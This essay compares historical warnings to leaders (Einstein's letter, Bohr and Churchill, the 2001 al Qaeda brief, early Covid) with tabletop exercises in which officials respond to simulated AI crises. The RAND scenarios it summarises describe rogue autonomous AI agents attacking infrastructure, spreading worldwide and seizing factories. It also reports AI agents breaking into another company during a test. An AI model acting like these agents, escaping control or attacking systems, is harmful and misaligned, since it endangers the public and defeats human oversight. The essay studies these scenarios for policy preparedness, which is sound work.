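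## Did competing crises block earlier warnings to leaders?

Older warnings about other dangers are easier to study than warnings about AI, because many of the government papers are now public and the outcomes are known. Franklin Roosevelt heard in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and Winston Churchill heard in 1944 that the bomb could start an arms race. George W. Bush heard in 2001 that al Qaeda wanted to attack inside the United States. In early 2020, Donald Trump and Boris Johnson heard about a new virus spreading in China. All five were busy with other things, but that alone doesn't show that those things interfered with their responses.

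### Roosevelt and the uranium letter

The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues first approached Albert Einstein because they wanted to keep the Belgian Congo's uranium ore out of German hands. The Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020) recounts that Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, suggested warning the president as well. In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium seemed almost certain in the immediate future. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* quotes his warning that one bomb carried by boat "might very well destroy the whole port", though he thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and help pay for experiments.

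Sachs didn't want to post the letter because, according to the Nuclear Museum, he thought public figures were "punch-drunk with printer's ink". He waited for a long meeting at which he could read the material aloud. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. The war can therefore explain at most the last 40 of the 70 days between the date on the letter and the meeting.

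Accounts differ on where the letter was in the meantime. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Energy Department history, states that Roosevelt had received it and took more than two months to see Sachs. The Library of Congress states that Sachs kept it until the meeting, which fits better with his wish to present it himself. Szilard and his colleagues saw the silence as a sign that Roosevelt did not take the danger seriously, but if Sachs still had the letter, Roosevelt had not yet seen it.

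Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money. Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. "This requires action," Roosevelt told his military adviser, according to the National Archives' *Found in the Archives* (2011). OSTI attributes the decision to his belief that the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such bombs. So the war had delayed the meeting, but it was also the main reason Roosevelt acted on the letter.

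Roosevelt's first steps were small. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, Roosevelt (1939) wrote that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy. By November an advisory committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments. The first government money, about $6,000, came early the next year. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, began only in 1942, after the evidence had improved. Graham Farmelo, in Scientific American's *The First Nuclear Arms Race*, credits two scientists in Birmingham, England, with the first really clear picture of how a bomb could work, in March 1940. Roosevelt seems to have discounted the warning sensibly, taking a cheap step while it was uncertain and an enormous one once other people had confirmed it.

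### Churchill and Bohr's appeal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. He wanted Britain and the United States to discuss control of the atomic bomb with the Soviet Union before anyone used it. Churchill kept interrupting to talk to his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, about other things, and Bohr later said, "He scolded us like two schoolboys." When Bohr asked at the end of the half-hour whether he might write, Churchill replied that he would be honoured to get a letter, "but not about politics".

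Taken alone, the meeting looks like a failure of attention, and Bohr was partly to blame. Henry Dale, the Royal Society's president and a supporter of Bohr, had worried beforehand about his "inarticulate whisper". Bohr's follow-up letter (Bohr 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*) was no clearer. He warned of "a weapon of devastating power" and mentioned the problem of effective control, but did not ask Churchill to do anything specific.

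But Churchill had already turned down a much clearer version of the warning. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) uses British archives to show that Bohr's visit was part of a campaign by Churchill's own advisers. On 21 March Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's atomic work, wrote that the choice was between international control and an arms race with the Soviets. He proposed briefing the War Cabinet and the military chiefs, setting up a committee under the foreign secretary to study control, and inviting the Russians to take part soon. Cherwell supported him. Churchill rejected the plan without much explanation, and did so again in April. He wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's pleas to tell more people about the atomic work.

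The committee would have taken very little of Churchill's time, since other people would have done the work. That counts heavily against the idea that the landings were to blame. So does the memorandum that Churchill and Roosevelt signed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September, long after the landings. It stated that the proposal for an international agreement on the bomb's "control and use, is not accepted" (Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944)). They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

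Roosevelt had given Bohr a better hearing. *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, a newsletter by johnw, reports that their meeting on 26 August lasted an hour and a half and that Bohr's son, who was there, thought the president seemed taken with the ideas. Roosevelt signed the memorandum less than four weeks later. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that Roosevelt was then "very much disturbed in regard to security". Roosevelt wanted to know whether his officials trusted Bohr and how Bohr's friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge, had learned of the project.

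Hymans doubts that Churchill understood the danger. When Churchill approved the British bomb project in 1941, he wrote that he was "quite content with the existing explosives". In the spring of 1945 he took nearly three weeks to answer a question about Britain's consent to using the bomb on Japan, and almost another month to return the draft orders. Hymans thinks he valued the project mostly as a way to bind Britain to the United States. Other historians, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that he had long wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. A draft he wrote in March 1945 supports this, saying that six months' lead would matter in a "show-down with Russia". Hymans attributes that remark to a burst of temper about Charles de Gaulle.

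I think most readers of the 1945 delays would agree that Hymans has the stronger argument, but it does not support the view that competing crises kept leaders from paying attention to warnings. On 22 July 1945 Churchill read the full report of the first atomic test and grasped what the weapon meant. Understanding the danger better made him keener to exploit the bomb's advantage, and he dropped his objection to telling the Russians because he wanted to use it "as an argument in our favour" in negotiations.

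### Bush and the brief of 6 August 2001

George W. Bush had no war to distract him in the summer of 2001. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September, lists the main business of his first months as the collapse of the Middle East peace process, an American spy plane brought down in China, relations with Russia, missile defence and the Persian Gulf. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, asked on 25 January for an urgent Principals Committee meeting on al Qaeda. The committee met often on other subjects but did not meet on al Qaeda until 4 September. The delay came more from the order in which officials took up issues than from a crisis. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, first wanted the deputies to work out a policy that also covered Afghanistan and Pakistan.

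Warnings did reach President Bush. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, briefed him in person most mornings, and more than 40 articles in the daily brief between January and 10 September 2001 concerned Bin Ladin. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* prints most of the famous article, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th that year on Bin Ladin or al Qaeda and the first about a possible domestic attack. Bush had prompted it by asking several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States.

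Much of the article was history, some dating back to 1993. The CIA's analysts mentioned surveillance of federal buildings in New York and activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings", but they gave no date, target or method. They also said the FBI had about 70 related investigations under way, which Bush told the commission he found heartening. Nobody called a meeting of the National Security Council or its counterterrorism group to discuss the article, and the commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers again discussed the threat of an attack in the United States before September.

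The government responded more actively to the threat abroad that summer than at home. Officials closed the embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and worked with some 20 countries to break up terrorist cells, which may have prevented attacks on two or three embassies. The reports about overseas targets were more specific, and agencies working abroad had what one official called a "playbook". The domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to write one. Officials briefed several of them on the threat on 5 July, but those at the meeting understood that they were not to send warnings to their field offices.

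The 9/11 Commission accepted in *Foresight-and Hindsight* that both Bush and Bill Clinton knew Bin Ladin was dangerous, but doubted that either understood how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. It concluded that "the threat had not yet become compelling". Before the September 11 attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Even Clarke, in a note a week before the attacks, asked Rice to imagine hundreds of dead, not thousands. He later conceded that following his advice immediately would not have prevented the attacks.

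Judging by past attacks, giving al Qaeda a middling priority was defensible. It would have been easier to defend if officials had debated it. The intelligence agencies produced no national estimate of the terrorist danger between 1997 and the September 11 attacks, so officials who thought it unprecedented and officials who thought it a nuisance never had to resolve their disagreement. The military options were also poor. General Hugh Shelton developed as many as 13 strike plans and recommended none of them.

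### Trump, Johnson and the new virus

Trump heard about Covid-19 during his first impeachment trial, which ran from 16 January to 5 February 2020. In *Rage* (2020), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, told Trump on 28 January that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. The next day, the trade adviser Peter Navarro wrote in a memo that the virus could kill more than half a million Americans. Trump later said he had not seen the memo.

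On 31 January, while the trial was still going on, the administration barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, which makes it harder to blame impeachment for the slow response. The delay after the acquittal is stronger evidence against that explanation. Trump told Woodward on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than a bad flu, but his government did not advise Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people until 16 March. Three days later, he told Woodward that he had wanted to play the danger down to avoid causing panic. When the Senate leader Mitch McConnell suggested that impeachment had distracted the government, Trump answered that he didn't think he would have done any better without it. The dates support him, though he also had his pride to protect.

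The United States never set up a commission on Covid like the 9/11 Commission. Instead, two House panels issued reports, which split along party lines. In 2022, the Democratic-led panel blamed the administration for political interference in public health. In 2024, the Republican-led panel credited the travel restrictions with saving lives.

Britain left the European Union on 31 January 2020, a week after ministers held their first emergency meeting on Covid-19. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair one until 2 March. In its November 2025 report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called February "a lost month" and the overall response "too little, too late", and found that Johnson should have realised sooner that the emergency needed a prime minister's leadership. He seems to have had little or no briefing on the virus during the mid-February school holiday. He had just reshuffled his Cabinet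 and parts of the country were flooded, but the Brexit deadline had passed and trade talks had not started. The inquiry cited modelling that a lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. The number depends heavily on the model, but it is hard to dispute that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths.

### Why the pandemic exercises changed so little

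Both governments had rehearsed for a pandemic. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British simulation of severe flu. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient. Exercise Alice, a smaller simulation held that February, dealt with a coronavirus and raised the questions about protective equipment and quarantine that ministers faced four years later. In 2019 a US exercise called Crimson Contagion simulated a respiratory virus that travellers brought back from China, with 586,000 American deaths. Federal agencies could not agree on who was in charge, and supplies ran short.

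Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the government had fully addressed only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus by June 2020. Brexit was part of the reason, because the Cabinet Office had put 56 of the 94 staff in its emergency planning unit onto preparations for leaving the EU without a deal. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that one problem crowded out another, but it happened among planners, a year or more before the warning reached Johnson. Some of the no-deal work also improved departments' ability to handle a crisis.

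Brexit only partly explains why Britain was poorly prepared for Covid. The Covid inquiry's first report, in 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its strategy assumed flu and included little on stopping a virus from spreading. In the United States, the draft findings of Crimson Contagion were ready only in October 2019, and many of the incoming officials who had attended a pandemic exercise before Trump's inauguration had left by 2020. South Korean specialists were better prepared. Reuters reported that in December 2019 they rehearsed an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia in a family back from China, and that when the real outbreak arrived weeks later, they used the testing method they had already worked out.

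### What the cases have in common

| Leader | Who warned | How specific | Competing business | Action on offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, 1939 | Einstein and Szilard, through Sachs | Clear about the weapon, unsure it would work | War in Europe | A contact for physicists, ore, some money | Small committee; full project in 1942 |
| Churchill, 1944 | Anderson, Cherwell, Bohr | Anderson clear, Bohr vague | Normandy landings | A study of control, then talks with Moscow | Refusal, repeated in September |
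| Bush, 2001 | CIA, Clarke | No date, target or method | Ordinary foreign policy | Plans abroad, almost none at home | Alerts overseas; attacks five weeks after the brief |
| Trump, 2020 | O'Brien, Navarro | Estimate of deaths | Impeachment, China trade | Travel limits, testing, distancing | Travel limits in days; distancing advice in mid-March |
| Johnson, 2020 | Scientists and health officials | Growing evidence of spread | Brexit, reshuffle, floods | A flu plan that did not fit | Lockdown on 23 March |

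A specific warning helps most when it shows officials where to act. Officials closed the embassy in Yemen after a threat against it, but talk of an attack somewhere in America led to no closures. Churchill, however, rejected Anderson's memo even though it was also specific.

Leaders listen to messengers they trust, but perhaps that trust doesn't achieve much more. Sachs's friendship with Roosevelt got him a second meeting, at breakfast, which may well have decided the matter. Tenet saw Bush almost every day and Churchill relied on Cherwell, so lack of access was not the problem in 2001 or 1944.

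Ready options seem to matter more, since the quick responses (the uranium committee, the alerts abroad, the travel limits) were all things a government could order at once. Churchill is again the exception, because he had an easy option and refused it, probably because it led towards sharing the bomb. Bohr was asking for restraint towards a rival, which is harder to get any wartime leader to accept than Einstein's request that Roosevelt keep up with one.

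### The warnings that nobody remembers

Historians didn't pick these cases at random. People study the warnings that came before disasters, so the sample is full of leaders who failed. Most of them were also busy, as leaders nearly always are. If a head of government faces some crisis nine weeks out of ten, about nine in ten ignored warnings will coincide with one even if crises have no effect on how leaders respond. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often leaders act on warnings in busy and quiet weeks, including warnings that were not followed by a disaster. Hardly anyone records those warnings outside a few fields such as nuclear early warning.

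Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorist threats. Officials had worried about the Fourth of July in 2001, but the day passed quietly. Warnings that lead to effective precautions tend to look like false alarms afterwards, so the quiet day could mean either that the reports were wrong or that heightened security made al Qaeda wait, and there were signs of a delay.

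Busy leaders do sometimes act quickly. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, eleven days before a presidential election. But leaders who act can be wrong. In 1976 Gerald Ford, also in the middle of an election campaign, backed vaccinating the whole American population against a swine flu pandemic that his health officials feared but that never came. The government stopped the programme after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness, by which time more than 40 million people had received it.

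Even Einstein's appeal to Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb, the most famous success on the list, is doubtful as a warning. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein later said he would not have urged Roosevelt to support the research if he had known that.

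## What do officials decide in simulated AI crises?

No government has yet faced a large-scale loss of control over AI, so researchers use tabletop exercises to ask officials how they would respond. Participants take official roles and talk through their response to an invented scenario. Sitting heads of government generally don't take part. The best-documented exercises on advanced AI simulate the meeting just before a leader's decision, where senior officials work out what to recommend.

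RAND probably runs the largest series of simulated AI crises. By October 2025 its researchers had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, using more than 1,400 hours of players' time, according to RAND's Rich Girven. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### How RAND's "Day After" games work

A game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. In the standard version, 10 to 16 people sit as the US Principals Committee, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

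The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. The players discuss what the country should aim for, review options from their fictional staff and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and they decide again. At the end, they look back at their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

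Note-takers record which questions the players' decisions depended on, what capabilities the players wished the government had, and which ready-made plans, or "playbooks", they wanted. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

RAND chose this method because it expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, with too much uncertainty for lawmakers to settle it in advance. Part of the attention view is therefore built into the games. Each game also begins with the country's most senior officials already in a room and two hours set aside for AI, so it largely skips the stages at which a leader receives a warning and gives it priority.

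### Robot Insurgency, first turn: an unknown attacker

Four groups played Robot Insurgency over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations, and 17 were current or former US officials. The last group consisted of 11 of these officials.

The scenario opens with a massive cyberattack on the United States. It hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

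All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because each suspect called for a different response. If it was China, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to act before Beijing could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, players thought they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI agent acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its help to contain an AI agent.

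A calculation with invented scores shows how much depends on identifying the attacker. Suppose only China or a rogue AI agent could be responsible.

| Response | Score if China attacked | Score if an AI agent attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 10 | −40 |
| Cooperate with China | −20 | 30 |
| Defend networks only | 5 | 5 |

With these figures, cooperating is best if China is less than 50% likely to be responsible, and mobilising is best only if it is more than 90% likely. Between 50% and 90%, officials do best to defend their networks and wait for evidence. At 70%, for example, mobilising and cooperating both score −5, while defending scores 5.

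Now suppose that China, if responsible, will attack again and do another 40 of damage unless the United States mobilises. At 70%, mobilising still scores −5, but defending falls to −23 and cooperating to −33. Mobilising is now best above 50%, and waiting is no longer best at any probability. Players in all four runs did worry about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about them would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps.

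Smith and colleagues report that players looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues do not report how many groups leaned towards blaming China.

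Players in every run also wanted to switch machines off, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could coordinate a shutdown across the country. With no better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies own most of the machines, and many robots come from abroad, so the government would need help from both the companies and foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, because an attacker might compromise a software switch. Two of the groups discussed such switches afterwards and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Nobody could estimate what a large shutdown would do to the economy.

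### Robot Insurgency, second turn: a rogue AI

A week later in the game, officials learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Players in all four runs now said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital. They wished Washington already had a back channel to Beijing for this kind of danger, because they could not build one in the time available. But they also feared that China or another state would take advantage of American weakness, so they asked for ways to deter it, which would mean threatening Beijing while asking for its help.

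Every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that any joint response would need. Two groups discussed what ordinary citizens should do but could not agree. Some players thought the public should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

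Even a catastrophe caused by AI agents did not persuade every player that AI development should slow down. In every run, at least some argued that the United States would need more AI to defend itself against AI attacks.

Many players thought that an effective response might be almost impossible by this point, largely because the exercise is designed so that the agents have already spread everywhere before the players meet. The problem in the first turn is more realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Officials worried about China might not have first suspected an American company's own systems.

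### When the danger is a Chinese lead

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it claims represents AGI, and asks for direct government support.

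Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself, and they debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

The main disagreement came from players' differing beliefs about the danger. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

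Two Moonshots is probably the best evidence from any of these games about the rivalry view, because people in the same meeting, facing the same rival, reached different conclusions. Their recommendations depended on how seriously they took the safety warnings as well as on the rivalry, as in the simple racing game. But players who already wanted to beat China may also have played down the risks because it was convenient.

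Players were more willing to escalate in Cyber Surprise, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account in the newsletter Faster, Please of six sessions that RAND held in 2025. In this scenario, China has built an AI system called LING MAO that analyses, writes and repairs software. As it comes online, weaknesses in Chinese networks disappear at unprecedented speed, and American agencies lose access they have long relied on. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecoms firms, and Taiwan suffers cyber disruptions just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacker could be an AI system that has escaped its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

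Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit whatever access remained. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". If an option is about to expire, waiting for better evidence means giving it up. These players lacked reliable evidence about the Chinese system and even about the progress of comparable American models.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals deter each other's superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage. The players turned to sabotage within two hours, which suggests that the threat is believable. But they did so without knowing what the Chinese system could do or who had attacked them, and critics of the proposal fear that a war could start this way. RAND has since begun using a game called Breakwater to study when competitors in an AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each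 other down (RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026)). RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier game about how national leaders might handle AGI as it changes their economies and armed forces.

### Pandemics, lost jobs and unrest

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, causing a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons.

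Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it. Their views on this affected whether they wanted to restrict the models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They also disagreed about what should justify escalation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. A government could justify that spending without settling these disputes, since early warning would also help in a natural pandemic.

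RAND's 26 economic and social games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, had a different mix of players. American, European and Asian leaders of companies and civil society groups played alongside former officials and policy specialists. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* describes a warning, raised in nearly every game, that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than unemployment systems or retraining could help them. Income tax revenue would then shrink just as the public needed more from the state. Players also feared that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight.

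Competition with China made these problems harder. Adopting AI slowly could limit unrest at home but lose economic and political ground to China, and players found no good solution. They did suggest practical ways to limit the damage, such as monitoring the job market in real time and authorising emergency spending before a crisis, though a legislature would have to approve that spending while the danger still looked remote.

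A separate report, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, also covers 26 games, played from June 2025 to February 2026. Both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario and cover many of the same months, so they may share some games. Combining their results could count the same players' opinions twice.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and fears about AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond. They concluded that such campaigns succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. The scenario is plausible, but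 playing it might make officials quicker to dismiss a genuine warning about AI as foreign propaganda.

### European cabinets, Canada and Intelligence Rising

RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members, a role closer to that of a European head of government than a seat on an American committee would be. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, which were based on the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

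The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals are now using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against its developer would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a company the country regards as a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run, so the players can no longer solve the problem through whatever influence they have over FlowGPT's developer.

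Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. They also had no independent way to judge what FlowGPT could do, so they relied on the developer's account. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. Officials disagreed about how widely to share intelligence on the threat, and whether potential adversaries should receive it.

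The players also discussed how to use the crisis to get money and political support for lasting improvements, which fits the idea that a disaster can open a policy window. The finding that governments need their own experts is also convincing, although it suits AISI, which helped run the exercises and does expert testing of this kind.

In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, organised a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which treats its findings as preliminary, considers the possibility that someone will develop AGI or superintelligence within five years. The dangers it lists give no simple answer on whether to speed up or slow down, because a country that adopts AI too slowly could decline economically and militarily, while one that relies on it too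 much could gradually remove people from decisions.

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form role-playing game, and researchers in Oxford later gave it formal rules. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They found that races between players made the simulated world less stable and that companies' interests often conflicted with those of their governments. They also found that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, but that the agreements players reached were fragile.

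Forty-three games is a large number for this field, but the designers of any game about an AI race have to decide how dangerous racing is. If they make it very dangerous, racing will often end badly for players, and facilitators will repeatedly see the value of cooperation. The fragility of the agreements is more informative, because players broke or weakened them after seeing for themselves what cooperation could achieve.

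AI companies have also run their own exercises, according to press reports from October 2026. Company staff know more about unreleased models than most officials do, but these exercises are poor evidence of what a government would decide.

### When players escalate and when they cooperate

Players across the American games were most willing to escalate when they feared an irreversible loss. In Two Moonshots they feared losing AGI itself, and in Cyber Surprise they feared losing a position that American agencies had long held in Chinese networks. Expecting another attack had a similar effect in Robot Insurgency. In each case, waiting seemed to favour the rival, so caution looked risky.

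Players wanted to cooperate with China when the danger threatened both countries and came from neither government. The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency fit that description once intelligence agencies had identified them. In Two Moonshots, the AGI programme fit it only for players who believed the technology might endanger everyone. A leader's willingness to call Beijing may therefore depend more on whether a warning describes a danger the two countries share than on how frightening it is.

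Players in different scenarios lacked many of the same things. They couldn't identify attackers quickly, test AI models without relying on the developers, or switch off dangerous systems selectively, and they often had no plan. RAND's method explains part of the similarity, since its note-takers look specifically for capabilities and playbooks that players want. The note-takers might record little from a player who thought that the government should do less, or that no new capability would help.

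These reports also do not make clear what officials finally decided. Smith and colleagues describe the players' concerns in detail, but do not say how many groups recommended a particular action to the president. Their players agreed more firmly on what they wished the government had done beforehand than on what it should do next.

### Do the games make AI compete with another crisis?

In these exercises, players usually meet because of AI. During a real oil shock, a cabinet might give an AI warning ten minutes at the end of its agenda, or postpone it. None of RAND's main AI scenarios reproduces that choice, although Cyber Surprise comes close by including a typhoon that AI did not cause. But the typhoon strikes Taiwan during the cyber crisis and threatens the same chip factories and communications, so players can treat the two as one emergency.

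The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise on 21 July 2026 that combined a military crisis with AI-related attacks. Members of two House committees played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played the Chinese government. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a scenario set in summer 2027, when Chinese forces have effectively quarantined Taiwan and are preparing cyberattacks on the American transport networks that would carry troops and supplies.

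Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent. China's agent first attacked West Coast ports, causing delays of three to five days. When the Americans defended the main transport hubs, it attacked the logistics software and data they had left undefended.

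Defense One (2026) reports that participants also had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. Reporters had to leave before the lawmakers played so that the lawmakers could speak frankly.

CSIS argues that even a short port closure could take up senior officials' time as they tried to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal or starting a war. If so, a rival could cause a second crisis to overload leaders already dealing with the first. The exercise illustrates that possibility but does not measure it, because players rationed tokens rather than hours. CSIS also recommends that Congress fund more games with AI agents and work with think tanks such as CSIS.

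The Republic of Agora (2025) describes three cyber wargames that provide better evidence on priorities. Players faced a crisis at home and one abroad at the same time, and they agreed that recovery at home had to come first. But in the China scenario, they were eager to hand that work to domestic agencies. They also disagreed about whether the public needed to see a sharp response abroad. One player dismissed secret retaliation, saying "Nobody’s gonna know about it."

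This is close to what the narrower version of the attention view predicts. Senior officials dealt with the foreign crisis themselves and delegated the problem that other agencies already knew how to handle. A loss of control over AI would have been harder to delegate because no department is clearly responsible for it.

Inverted Rook, a RAND game that isn't about AI, also combines a war abroad with disruption at home. It brings together national security officials, emergency managers and the private companies that run infrastructure. *Inverted Rook* (2026) warns that existing emergency systems suit short disasters in one region and could break down in a long crisis. The game does not include a warning about AI, but one that arrived in the third month of such a crisis would probably fare worse than one that arrived in the first week.

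Researchers could use existing simulation formats to test the effect of competing crises. They could give some groups only an AI warning, and others the same warning along with papers on a war and a jump in oil prices. They would compare how long each group spent on AI and what it recommended. Some groups would need to receive a warning that turned out to be false. Otherwise players would learn to take every warning seriously, and researchers could not tell whether they discount warnings sensibly.

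### How far to trust the results

The players are not representative of the people who would decide in a real crisis. RAND looked for officials whose work touched on AI or national security, then added people who had shown an interest in AI and people whom other guests or its own AI experts recommended. This is a sensible way to find well-informed players, but someone who agrees to spend two hours on rogue AI probably takes the subject more seriously than a typical Cabinet member. In the third run of Robot Insurgency, only one of the 12 players had worked in the US government.

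Players in a simulation won't lose an election or order an attack that kills real people. That could make them bolder, because their mistakes do no real harm, or more cooperative, because no voter will accuse them of weakness towards China. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, so a real cabinet wouldn't necessarily be more careful.

The designers also have a great deal of influence. They choose the attacker, write the options that the fictional staff present, and decide what the second turn reveals. A facilitator who asks about China first may get a different discussion from one who starts with hospitals. The RAND team made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options between runs to sharpen the discussion. The changes probably improved the later games, but they could also explain differences between groups.

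Four runs are too few to support claims about what officials usually do. If only half of all groups would make a certain choice, all four groups would still make it one time in 16. With ten runs, as in Viral Uplift, all ten would make it about one time in 1,000. These figures are correct only if the groups are independent samples of real decision makers, which is a favorable assumption given how RAND recruited the players.

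RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the 26 economic and social games, and people then reviewed the result. Such a tool could omit from the reports a minority opinion that a human reader would have noticed. Several donors to the RAND centre that runs the games, including Jaan Tallinn and Good Ventures, also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but choosing to run a series of games about AI catastrophes can still make such catastrophes seem more likely than they are.

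Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and the games are much more useful for preparedness. If a player asks which power stations to disconnect first and nobody knows whether a list exists, the organisers can check after the game. Whether there is a list doesn't depend on how realistic the rogue AI was or how the players felt. The games can also show officials that two of their plans conflict, such as mobilising against China and asking it for help, before they have to choose between them in a real crisis.

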